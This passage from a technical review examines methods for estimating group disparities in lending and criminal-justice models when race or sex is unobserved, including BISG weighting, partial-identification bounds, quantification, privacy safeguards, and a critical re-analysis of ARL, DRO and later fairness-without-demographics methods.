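Chen and colleagues studied two ways of measuring a gap between groups when group membership is estimated. The first assigns a person to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, and leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed the threshold for any group. The second counts each person partly in every group, in proportion to their estimated probabilities. The table applies both methods to the two neighbourhoods, with a threshold of 50%. The first two policies and their threshold results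 come from Chen and colleagues, and the other figures are new calculations for the same neighbourhoods.

| Lending policy | True gap, A minus B | Gap with a threshold | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the first neighbourhood, nobody in the second | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| First: 70% of A, 80% of B. Second: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
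| First: 60% of A, 50% of B. Second: 55% of A, 45% of B | 12 points | 9 points | 4 points |

Under the first policy, the threshold method counts B's successful applicants as members of A and A's rejected applicants as members of B, which turns a gap of 40 points into one of 100. Weighting gives the right answer because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In general, its error in a group's approval rate is

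$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\text{membership},\ \text{approval}\mid Z)\right]}{\Pr(\text{membership})},$$

where Z stands for the columns behind the estimate. If A's members do better than neighbours from B, as in the last row, weighting understates the gap. If they do worse, it overstates it.

Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race, so they could compare the estimates with the truth. They estimated race from location alone because the public file has no surnames. The threshold method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Lowering the threshold reduced the overstatement, but they warn against relying on this because the improvement came from two opposing errors partly cancelling. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the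 share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) examines what a lender can know without assuming how the errors behave. One dataset contains the decisions, another contains S, and they share only a few columns, such as surname and postcode. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants from a postcode belong to a group, and the lender approved 50 of the 100. It may have approved none of the group's members or all 40, so their approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. If 95 of the applicants were members, the lender must have approved between 45 and 50 of them, which narrows the range to 47% to 53%.

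More records can't remove this ambiguity. If s is the group's share among people with the same shared columns, and a is the share approved, the share who are both members and approved must lie between

$$\max(0,\ s+a-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(s,a).$$

The gap can be calculated exactly only if the shared columns determine S or the decision, or if the lender adds a strong assumption, such as that group and approval are unrelated among people with the same surname and postcode. On mortgage data, Kallus and colleagues tried county, income and both together as the shared columns. All the resulting ranges were wide and contained the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero.

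An outside dataset avoids the problem if it has the protected attribute and every column the lender's model uses, because the model's inputs determine its decision. The lender or an adversary can run the model on the outside records and compare the groups directly, provided the outside population is similar enough to the lender's.

### Narrowing the range with a few known values

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) combines estimated probabilities for everyone with true values of the protected attribute for a small sample. It calculates the weighted gap and the slope of a straight line relating approval to the estimated probability of belonging to A. In the last row of the table, approval is 57% in the first neighbourhood and 48% in the second, and the probabilities of belonging to A are 0.7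 and 0.3. The slope is therefore 0.09/0.40, or 22.5 points. The true gap of 12 points lies between the weighted gap of 4 points and the slope.

The true gap falls between the two figures if members of A do better than members of B with the same estimated probability of belonging to A, and if, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability do better than people with a lower one. It also falls between them if both relationships are reversed. The second policy in the table does not meet this condition because B's members do better than their neighbours from A. Its range, from 18 to 115 points, does not include the true gap of 10. The lender can check the condition using the sample with known values.

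Elzayn and colleagues tested this on models of voter turnout in six southern US states. They used 150,000 voters per state and assumed that race was known for only 1,500 of them. Their ranges were on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues. Both sets of ranges contained the true gaps, allowing for sampling error, but the wider ones typically ran from −0.5 to 0.5 and so didn't show which group was ahead. A simpler alternative would be to compare the groups directly within the 1,500, which would have a margin of error of about six points if a quarter of them were Black.

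On COMPAS, the ranges were only 1.7 times narrower on average, even though the sample with known race was half of the 1,226 test records. The race estimates came from a model trained on Florida voters' names, which used only first and last names to distinguish Black defendants from others with 73% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86. Lahoti and colleagues' adversary reached 61% accuracy without names. This difference supports the view that the choice of columns limited the adversary's score.

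McCartan and colleagues correct disparities estimated with BISG by treating surname as an instrument. They assume that surname is related to the outcome only through race, after accounting for location and other known factors. On North Carolina voter records, the correction reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption can fail, for instance if surnames also reflect differences within a racial group that affect the outcome. McCartan and colleagues provide ways to deal with some of these failures.

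### Measuring groups without classifying individuals

Fabris and colleagues use quantification, which means estimating what share of a set of people belongs to a group instead of deciding who belongs to it. The simplest version runs an adversary on everyone, counts how many people it assigns to the group, and corrects the count using its known error rates:

$$\text{share of B}=\frac{\text{share assigned to B}-f}{t-f},$$

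where t is the share of B's members that the adversary assigns to B, and f is the share of A's members that it wrongly assigns there.

The adversary in the earlier examples had t = 0.60 and f = 0.07. If it assigns 17.6% of approved applicants to B, the corrected share is (0.176 − 0.07)/0.53, or 20%. The adversary misses 40% of B's members, and nearly a third of the applicants it assigns to B belong to A. The corrected share is still right because the formula depends on how often the adversary makes mistakes, not on which applicants it misclassifies.

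To measure the gap between groups, the lender needs a model trained without S, a small auxiliary dataset that includes S, and the records whose gap it wants to know. The procedure in Fabris and colleagues has four main steps:

1. Run the lender's model on the auxiliary dataset and separate the people it approves from those it rejects.
2. Train one quantifier on the approved people and another on the rejected people.
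3. Run the lender's model on the new records, separate them in the same way, and use the matching quantifier to estimate the group's share of each part.
4. Convert these shares into approval rates for each group.

Suppose the model approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the quantifiers estimate that the group makes up 20% of the approved and 40% of the rejected. The group then has about 3,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 were approved, for an approval rate of 33%. The approval rate for everyone else is 4,000/7,000, or 57%.

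Fabris and colleagues compared six quantification methods on sex in Adult and race in COMPAS. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points, for three of them and for a baseline that assumes the groups' shares are the same as in the auxiliary data. SLD, named after its inventors, alternately updates each person's probability and the group's overall share until the two agree.

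| What varied | Dataset | Counting assignments | Averaging probabilities | SLD | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares in the new records | Adult | 38.2 | 29.9 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| Group shares in the new records | COMPAS | 54.1 | 33.7 | 16.9 | 34.9 |
| Size of the auxiliary dataset only | Adult | 12.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Size of the auxiliary dataset only | COMPAS | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 2.9 |

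SLD performed far better than the other methods when the groups' shares changed, though the experiment used extreme changes, in which a group could make up anywhere from none to all of the approved or rejected people. When only the amount of auxiliary data changed, averaging probabilities was very accurate, but so was assuming no change. The success of averaging on COMPAS therefore doesn't show that the features helped. A lender whose auxiliary sample represents its applicants could measure the gap within that sample.

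Quantification still requires features that carry information about S. The denominator t − f equals 2b − 1, where b is the adversary's balanced accuracy. When b is 0.61, the denominator is 0.22, so a one-point error in the count becomes an error of about 4.5 points in the estimated share. When the groups' shares changed, the simple correction had an average error of 10.3 points on Adult and 49.5 points on COMPAS.

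It also needs t and f to stay the same in the new records. They stay the same even if the groups' shares change, as long as each group keeps the same mix of features among approved records and among rejected ones. They can change if a new marketing campaign attracts younger members of one group.

### The privacy cost of a successful adversary

An adversary that predicts a protected attribute accurately can also be used to infer it for people who chose not to disclose it. A lender could train one on 1,000 volunteers and then run it on every customer who left the question blank. Fabris and colleagues give the precedent of BISG, which researchers designed to measure disparities in health care across populations but which was later used to identify individual borrowers who might be eligible for payments in settlements over discriminatory car loans. They add that assigning someone a sensitive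 label can cause harm even when the label is correct, and that errors most affect people who don't fit a group's typical pattern.

Quantification reduces the need for individual predictions but doesn't prevent them. In some experiments, a corrected count estimated the group's share well even though the adversary behind it did worse than chance at classifying individuals. Anyone with access to that adversary could still use its predictions, and SLD made individual predictions somewhat more accurate. Even when the average score is low, a few people may be easy to identify.

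In LinkedIn's system, described by Osoba and colleagues, one team holds the survey answers and BISG probabilities, and another holds the ranking model's scores and outcomes. The teams match members through encrypted identifiers and add up encrypted values, so that only group totals are decrypted. The system creates the individual estimates when needed and deletes them afterwards. LinkedIn rejected an earlier design that would have stored a table of deliberately altered survey answers, because the table would have created a lasting link between members and racial labels.

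The system also alters survey answers at random before using them, so no single answer can be assumed to be true. With six categories, it could, for example, keep the true answer with probability 0.75 and replace it with each of the other five with probability 0.05. If 20% of respondents belong to a group, about 19% of the altered answers will name it. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.70 recovers the 20%, which is the same correction used in quantification. The alteration increases sampling error, which matters most for small groups.

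Encryption protects the inputs but does not make the estimates more accurate. LinkedIn's measurements weight people by their probability of belonging to each group, so they can have the bias that Chen and colleagues found, which Osoba and colleagues list among the known limitations. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, also warns that weak stand-ins for S can make a model look more or less biased than it is.

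A lender that runs the test can adopt similar limits without the encryption. It can let only the audit team use the adversary, report scores for groups instead of predictions for individuals, and delete the adversary once it has the scores. It should also tell the volunteers that it will use their answers to train a model that can predict the race of people who didn't answer.

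## Whether the test predicts which fairness methods will work

Lahoti and colleagues developed Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL), a method for training without group labels. It improved results on Adult and the law school data but not on COMPAS. To help explain the difference, they predicted race and sex from the features and labels, and the adversary's accuracy for race was lowest on COMPAS. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) treated ARL's failure on COMPAS and the difficulty of identifying race there as a single problem.

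The published results give little evidence that the test predicts whether ARL will work. If it does, a lender could run the test on a small sample with known race to find out whether ARL is worth trying.

### How ARL finds records to emphasise

ARL trains two models in alternation. The main model, with parameters θ, predicts the label, such as whether a borrower will repay. The reweighting network, with parameters φ, receives X and Y and gives each record a number f between 0 and 1. The objective is

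$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where h is the main model's prediction, ℓ is its loss (large when a confident prediction is wrong) and λ is the weight of the record. The network's parameters change to make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the main model's parameters change to make it small. The weights come from

$$\lambda_i=1+\frac{f_i}{\bar f},$$

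where λ<sub>i</sub> is the weight of record i, f<sub>i</sub> is the number that the network gives it, and f̄ is the average of those numbers over all n records. Adding 1 keeps every record in the training. Dividing by the average stops the network from raising the loss simply by making all the weights larger. If f is 1 for a third of the records and 0 for the rest, the weights are 4 and 1. On Adult, Lahoti and colleagues found that the weights clustered near those two values.

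Putting the weights into the objective and dividing by n gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i\;+\;\frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

The first term is the average loss over everyone, and the second is the average loss in the region the network emphasises. ARL can therefore help a hidden group only if the model's errors on that group are concentrated in some region the network can represent.

Suppose a protected group B makes up 20% of a lender's borrowers. The main model's average loss is 0.9 on B and 0.3 on everyone else, wherever they live. If B makes up 20% of every kind of record, the average loss is 0.42 in every region, and no choice of region raises the second term. Suppose instead that a fifth of all borrowers live in one postcode and 60% of them belong to B. The average loss there is 0.66, so the network can raise the second term by giving those borrowers a weight of 6 and everyone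 else a weight of 1. The extra weight applies to 60% of B and to the postcode's other borrowers.

### DRO and mislabelled records

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which Hashimoto and colleagues proposed for the same purpose in 2018, does not need a describable region. The user chooses a minimum group size α, as a fraction of the dataset, and training minimises the loss on the worst-performing group of at least that size. With α = 0.2, that group is the fifth of the records with the highest loss, whatever their features. DRO could therefore put extra weight on members of B even if they were spread evenly through the file.

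The drawback is that mislabelled records also have high losses. Suppose the main model gives a borrower a 95% chance of repaying. The loss is about 0.05 if the file correctly records that the borrower repaid, but about 3.0 if it wrongly records a default. Mislabelled records can make up much of the fifth with the highest losses, and training then pushes the model to fit the wrong labels.

Random labelling errors are less of a problem for ARL because they rarely form a pattern in X. But the network also takes Y as an input. If 10% of borrowers default and 5% of all labels are wrong, 32% of the recorded defaults are really repayments, while fewer than 1% of the recorded repayments are really defaults. The recorded defaults then form a simple region with many wrong labels, which even a linear network can describe.

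### The results on three datasets

Lahoti and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for Black and White men and women and averaged the results over ten runs. They tested DRO twice, once with α chosen as its inventors recommend and once with the α that gave the best overall AUC.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | DRO | DRO tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Worst group's AUC | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
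| Adult | Overall AUC | 0.898 | 0.874 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| LSAC | Worst group's AUC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC | Overall AUC | 0.813 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.823 |
| COMPAS | Worst group's AUC | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS | Overall AUC | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.699 | 0.743 |

On Adult, ARL raised the AUC for Black women from 0.875 to 0.942, a larger gain than the increase in worst-group AUC. White men then became the group with the lowest AUC, which had barely changed, from 0.879 to 0.881. The worst-group AUC under ordinary training, 0.867, is lower than any group's average, apparently because the worst group differed from run to run. The results for Black women varied a lot under ordinary training.

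On COMPAS, ARL lowered the AUC for White women, the worst-served group, by 1.6 points. Lahoti and colleagues described this as no notable difference, although the fall is twice the gain they counted as an improvement on LSAC. Both changes are small, and the COMPAS test set probably had only about 200 White women, which gives an AUC near 0.67 a margin of error of about eight points. Comparing two models on the same people reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. For Black women, the smallest group, ARL raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.785.

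Lahoti and colleagues attributed the lack of a clear gain on COMPAS to protected groups that are hard to identify and re-arrest labels that are noisy. To study noise, they flipped a fraction of the income labels in Adult at random, trained both methods on the altered data, and measured the AUC for women on an unaltered test set, repeating this ten times for each noise level. Both methods got worse as the noise increased. With α set to 0.2, they performed almost equally well until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Then DRO's performance dropped sharply, as one would expect once there are enough wrong labels to fill the whole worst-performing set.

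The experiment shows that random label errors can harm ARL, but it doesn't show that they did so on COMPAS. Nobody knows what share of the COMPAS labels is wrong, and errors caused by uneven policing are not random. If label errors explain the result, weak identifiability may not have contributed to it.

### What changed when the network knew the groups

If ARL failed on COMPAS because race and sex were hidden, supplying them should have fixed the problem. Lahoti and colleagues gave the true groups to several versions of the reweighting network. They also tried a simpler method without a network, which weights each record by the inverse of its group's share of the data. The table gives the worst group's AUC.

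| Basis for the weights | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| ARL with X and Y | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| ARL with race and sex | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| ARL with race, sex and Y | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.681 |
| ARL with X, Y, race and sex | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Group size | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Group size and label | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |

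The highest worst-group AUC on COMPAS is 0.681, only 0.7 points above ordinary training. ARL would have had little to gain even if the adversary had predicted race and sex perfectly, so hidden group membership can't fully explain its result. MinDiff, which uses race and sex, did worse still at 0.645, though it aims to narrow the gap in false positive rates rather than raise worst-group AUC.

Knowing the groups prevented most of the harm. Adding race and sex to X and Y raised the worst group's AUC by 1.5 points on COMPAS and 1.0 on LSAC, but didn't raise it on Adult. The benefit should be largest on COMPAS if its features reveal the least about the groups. Weak identifiability may therefore help explain why ARL made predictions worse for White women, but it doesn't explain why no version made them much better. The main model may already have been doing about as well as it could for White women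 with so few useful columns and so few examples.

The law school data show the opposite problem. ARL raised the AUC for the worst-served group, again White women, by nearly a point, even though the adversary could barely predict sex. The AUC for White men rose by 1.4 points, so ARL seems to have improved the model for most students without identifying the worst-served group.

### Predictable groups and predictable errors

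The test measures how well a model can predict who belongs to a group. ARL depends on whether a model can predict where the errors are. The lender's example shows how the two are related. If each group's average loss is the same in every region, the loss in a region exceeds the overall average by

$$(q-\pi)(L_B-L_A),$$

where q is B's share of the region, π is B's share of the whole file, and L<sub>B</sub> and L<sub>A</sub> are the average losses for B and for everyone else. For the postcode, this is (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.24, the difference between 0.66 and 0.42.

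A high score on the test means q can be far from π in some regions, but it gives no information about the second factor. If the main model performs equally well on both groups, the second factor is zero and the network gains nothing by emphasising B, even if postcode identifies every member of B. In Adult, for example, women are fairly easy to identify, but under ordinary training the AUC was 0.882 for both women and men.

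Errors can also follow a pattern unrelated to the protected groups. Suppose the lender's model does badly on self-employed borrowers because their incomes vary, and self-employment is equally common in both groups. The network can easily pick out these borrowers and will give them extra weight. They may benefit, but the gap between the groups need not change. If the model's errors on B are among other borrowers, it could even do worse on B, because B's records now have a smaller share of the total weight.

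Lahoti and colleagues saw something similar when they examined the weights on Adult. In their training data, 23% of people had high incomes, and the network gave high weights to all of them, including those whom the main model classified correctly. Correctly classified low earners kept a weight of about 1, so the network had largely learned to emphasise the rarer label.

Giving more weight to records with a rare label can help a small group without identifying it. When Lahoti and colleagues weighted records in the Adult dataset by group size alone, the AUC for Black women was 0.883. Weighting by both group size and label raised it to 0.932, close to ARL's 0.942. Much of ARL's benefit for Black women may therefore have come from giving more weight to high earners, who are especially rare among women.

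*Improving Identity-Robustness for Face Models* (2023) makes a related criticism. In every experiment, ARL was less fair across people's identities than the method the paper proposes. The paper attributes this to ARL's weights, which follow predicted loss instead of features that represent identity. Wang and colleagues warned in their 2025 survey that the "least advantaged group" found by such methods may consist mainly of misclassified records. Improving predictions for those records may do little for disadvantaged communities and can make the model sensitive to outliers.

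### Why three datasets are not enough

COMPAS had the lowest accuracy for predicting race and was the only dataset where ARL didn't raise the worst group's AUC. But COMPAS differs from the other two datasets in many ways, and some of those differences could explain ARL's results at least as well as the low accuracy does.

The datasets also differ in size. Adult has the most records and COMPAS by far the fewest, so ARL's gain in the worst group's AUC rises with the number of records. Accuracy in identifying race fits the gains less well, because it ranks LSAC ahead of Adult. Accuracy in identifying sex fits worst, because it was lowest on LSAC, where ARL brought a gain.

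The datasets also differ in label balance. High incomes are uncommon in Adult and so are bar exam failures in LSAC, but police re-arrested almost half of the defendants in COMPAS. If ARL works partly by emphasising the rarer label, it had less to correct on COMPAS.

Even a perfect match between two rankings of three datasets has a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck. Accuracy is also a poor measure for the comparison, because the adversary's accuracy for race on Adult and LSAC may be little higher than always guessing the larger group would give.

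A better experiment would keep the dataset fixed and change how much the reweighting adversary can learn about the groups. On Adult, the experimenter could remove "relationship" and other proxies for sex one by one from the adversary's inputs but keep them in the main model's. If ARL's benefit for women shrank as the adversary's balanced accuracy fell, that would be direct evidence for the link. Repeating the experiment on many datasets with similar sizes and label balance would show whether the result holds more widely.

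### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers have had mixed results with ARL. In an undated post on the blog *Bloggin on Responsible AI*, Fihey and Messin first ran the original code with its defaults because they didn't have the best settings. The overall AUC was 0.497 on Adult, 0.518 on LSAC and 0.536 on COMPAS, all close to chance. Tuning them raised the scores, but not to the published level.

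They then wrote their own version and searched for good settings. Its scores were close to the published ones on Adult and LSAC. On COMPAS, every score was below that of the original model with ordinary training. Fihey and Messin found no statistically significant improvement over a simple baseline on any dataset, with all p-values at 0.05 or more. The original gains are therefore a weak basis for judging the test, although ARL may still have an effect, since gains of about one point are hard to detect. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* provides another version of the code, with tuned settings and logs of the final runs.

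The choice of settings can matter more than the gains that Lahoti and colleagues reported. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) compared ways of choosing ARL's settings on Adult:

| Group labels used to choose the settings | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 55.1% |
| Estimated by a method called Antigone | 84.1% | 59.7% |
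| True groups | 84.1% | 62.7% |

Using true group labels to choose ARL's settings raised the worst group's accuracy by 7.6 points and barely reduced overall accuracy, although ARL still trained without the labels. A lender that knows the race of a small sample of borrowers may therefore gain more by using that sample to choose ARL's settings than by running the adversary on it.

A later comparison reversed the original finding on COMPAS. In *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, Luo, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that ARL raised the worst group's AUC from 0.411 to 0.443, while overall AUC fell from 0.643 to 0.562. They defined groups by age as well as race and sex, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The gain is also hard to call a success, because the model ranked people in the worst group less accurately than chance both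 with and without ARL.

### Later methods that keep or drop the link

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* classifies methods partly by what they assume about protected attributes, including whether other features can stand in for them. Some later methods also assume a link between the data and the hidden groups, but look for it somewhere other than in such features.

Luo and colleagues look for the link in a model's gradients, which indicate how each record would change the model's parameters during training. For the last layer of a neural network, they use

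$$g=z(x)\,|\hat y-y|,$$

where z(x) is the network's internal representation of the person's features and |ŷ − y| is the size of the prediction error. Two people have similar gradients if the network represents them similarly and makes errors of similar size on them. The method connects each record to the K records with the most similar gradients and calculates its weight from its own data and theirs. A single mislabelled record is then less likely to get a very large weight, because its neighbours affect the result.

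Luo and colleagues argue that gradients carry more information about protected groups than features do. Their proof depends on the prediction error adding information about S that X lacks. But once the model is trained, a record's gradient depends only on its own X and Y, so it can't contain more information about S than X and Y do together. ARL's network already receives both. Gradients may still make the information easier to use. To support their claim with real data, Luo and colleagues plotted hospital patients by race and found that the smallest of three groups was closer together by gradient than by features.

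The method had the best worst-group score on all three of their datasets, though the margins over ARL were small:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | ARL | Graph of gradients | Graph method without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (AUC) | 0.411 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.444 |
| Insurance claims (AUC) | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| Hospital diagnoses (top-20 accuracy) | 19.3% | 19.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% |

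Most of the advantage over ARL on the two larger datasets remained without the gradients, so averaging over similar records seems to matter more than the new link to protected groups. The insurance data also provide little evidence about real protected groups, because four anonymous columns stood in for them. When Luo and colleagues changed 10% of the labels, their method's performance fell more slowly than that of the other methods, some of which did worse than ordinary training. *Grad2Fair* (2026) also uses gradients, but for records connected in a graph.

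Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, present a method that learns its own way of dividing people, rather than trying to recover protected groups, and trains a separate classifier for each part. The aim is for each part to do at least as well with its own classifier as with a single classifier for everyone or with any other part's classifier.

On the COMPAS re-arrest data, this method was 64.7% accurate, compared with 62.0% for two classifiers split by race. A split by race, sex and age that imitated the method's learned split was 62.5% accurate. On Adult, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, splitting by the true protected group was less accurate than using a single classifier. Knowing the protected group therefore doesn't guarantee a useful split, partly because each classifier has fewer records to learn from.

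Cai and colleagues show theoretically that if their model can compute S from X, there is a learned division that does at least as well on their fairness objective as a division by S. But the method can also improve accuracy by finding a different division, so a low test score would not be a reason to reject the method.

Part of the improvement may come from a more flexible model, since the learned division uses a neural network, while the single classifier and the classifiers split by race are all logistic regressions. The two conditions also apply to the learned parts, not to racial groups, so a part could satisfy both even if the Black defendants in it had a much higher error rate than the rest. To check for this, the researcher would still need to know the race of at least some of the people.
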